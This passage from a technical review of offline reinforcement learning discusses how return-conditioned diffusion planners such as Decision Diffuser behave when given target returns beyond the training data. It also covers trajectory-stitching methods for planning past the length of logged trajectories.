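In *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, an extended version of the same work, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a replica of Decision Diffuser on Hopper medium-expert and tested it at a range of target returns, averaging ten episodes at each. The achieved return increased with the target up to about 320 and then decreased. They give 400 as the theoretical maximum and say that no training trajectory exceeds it.

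The decline therefore began well below the nominal limit. The scale of these returns suggests that they are discounted by 0.99 per step, as in BR-RCRL. With that discount, a Hopper expert's return is about 360. Targets near 400 would then exceed nearly everything in the data, and the curve would match the collapse that Nguyen and colleagues found in RvS just past the best logged returns. If 400 also corresponds to the value of 1 that Ajay and colleagues always request, their standard setting is past the peak. One dataset and ten episodes per target are not enough to settle this, and the sweep doesn't vary the guidance scale.

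Li and colleagues also derive advice on choosing a target when the reward model learns from human preferences. If unlabelled data are plentiful and the off-support cost is negligible, a target slightly above the average reward in the labelled data is enough to ensure that the generated examples do at least as well as that average. This target is much more cautious than the maximum that users of reward-conditioned policies normally enter.

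### Planning beyond the training range

Return-conditioned diffusion remains in use. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) applies Decision Diffuser's conditioning method to another type of generative model, because the method is simpler than classifier guidance and performed better. Its limits are also well known, and *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists distribution shift, poor selection among generated plans and heavy computation as weaknesses of guided planners.

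Two other papers from 2025 seek plans that are longer than the trajectories in the training data, rather than plans with a higher return. *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (2025) joins short logged trajectories into longer ones and adds these to the dataset before training the planner. In AntMaze, this greatly improved long routes learned from short, noisy exploration. Like the relabelling in R²CSL, the stitching gives the model examples of what the user will later request.

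*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) leaves the data unchanged and generates several short trajectories together, so that each continues from the one before. The combined plan reliably begins at the start and ends at the goal, but the middle can be impossible. In one giant maze, a plan made of nine pieces passed through walls. It met the start and goal conditions given to the model, but neither condition covered the part of the plan that went wrong.
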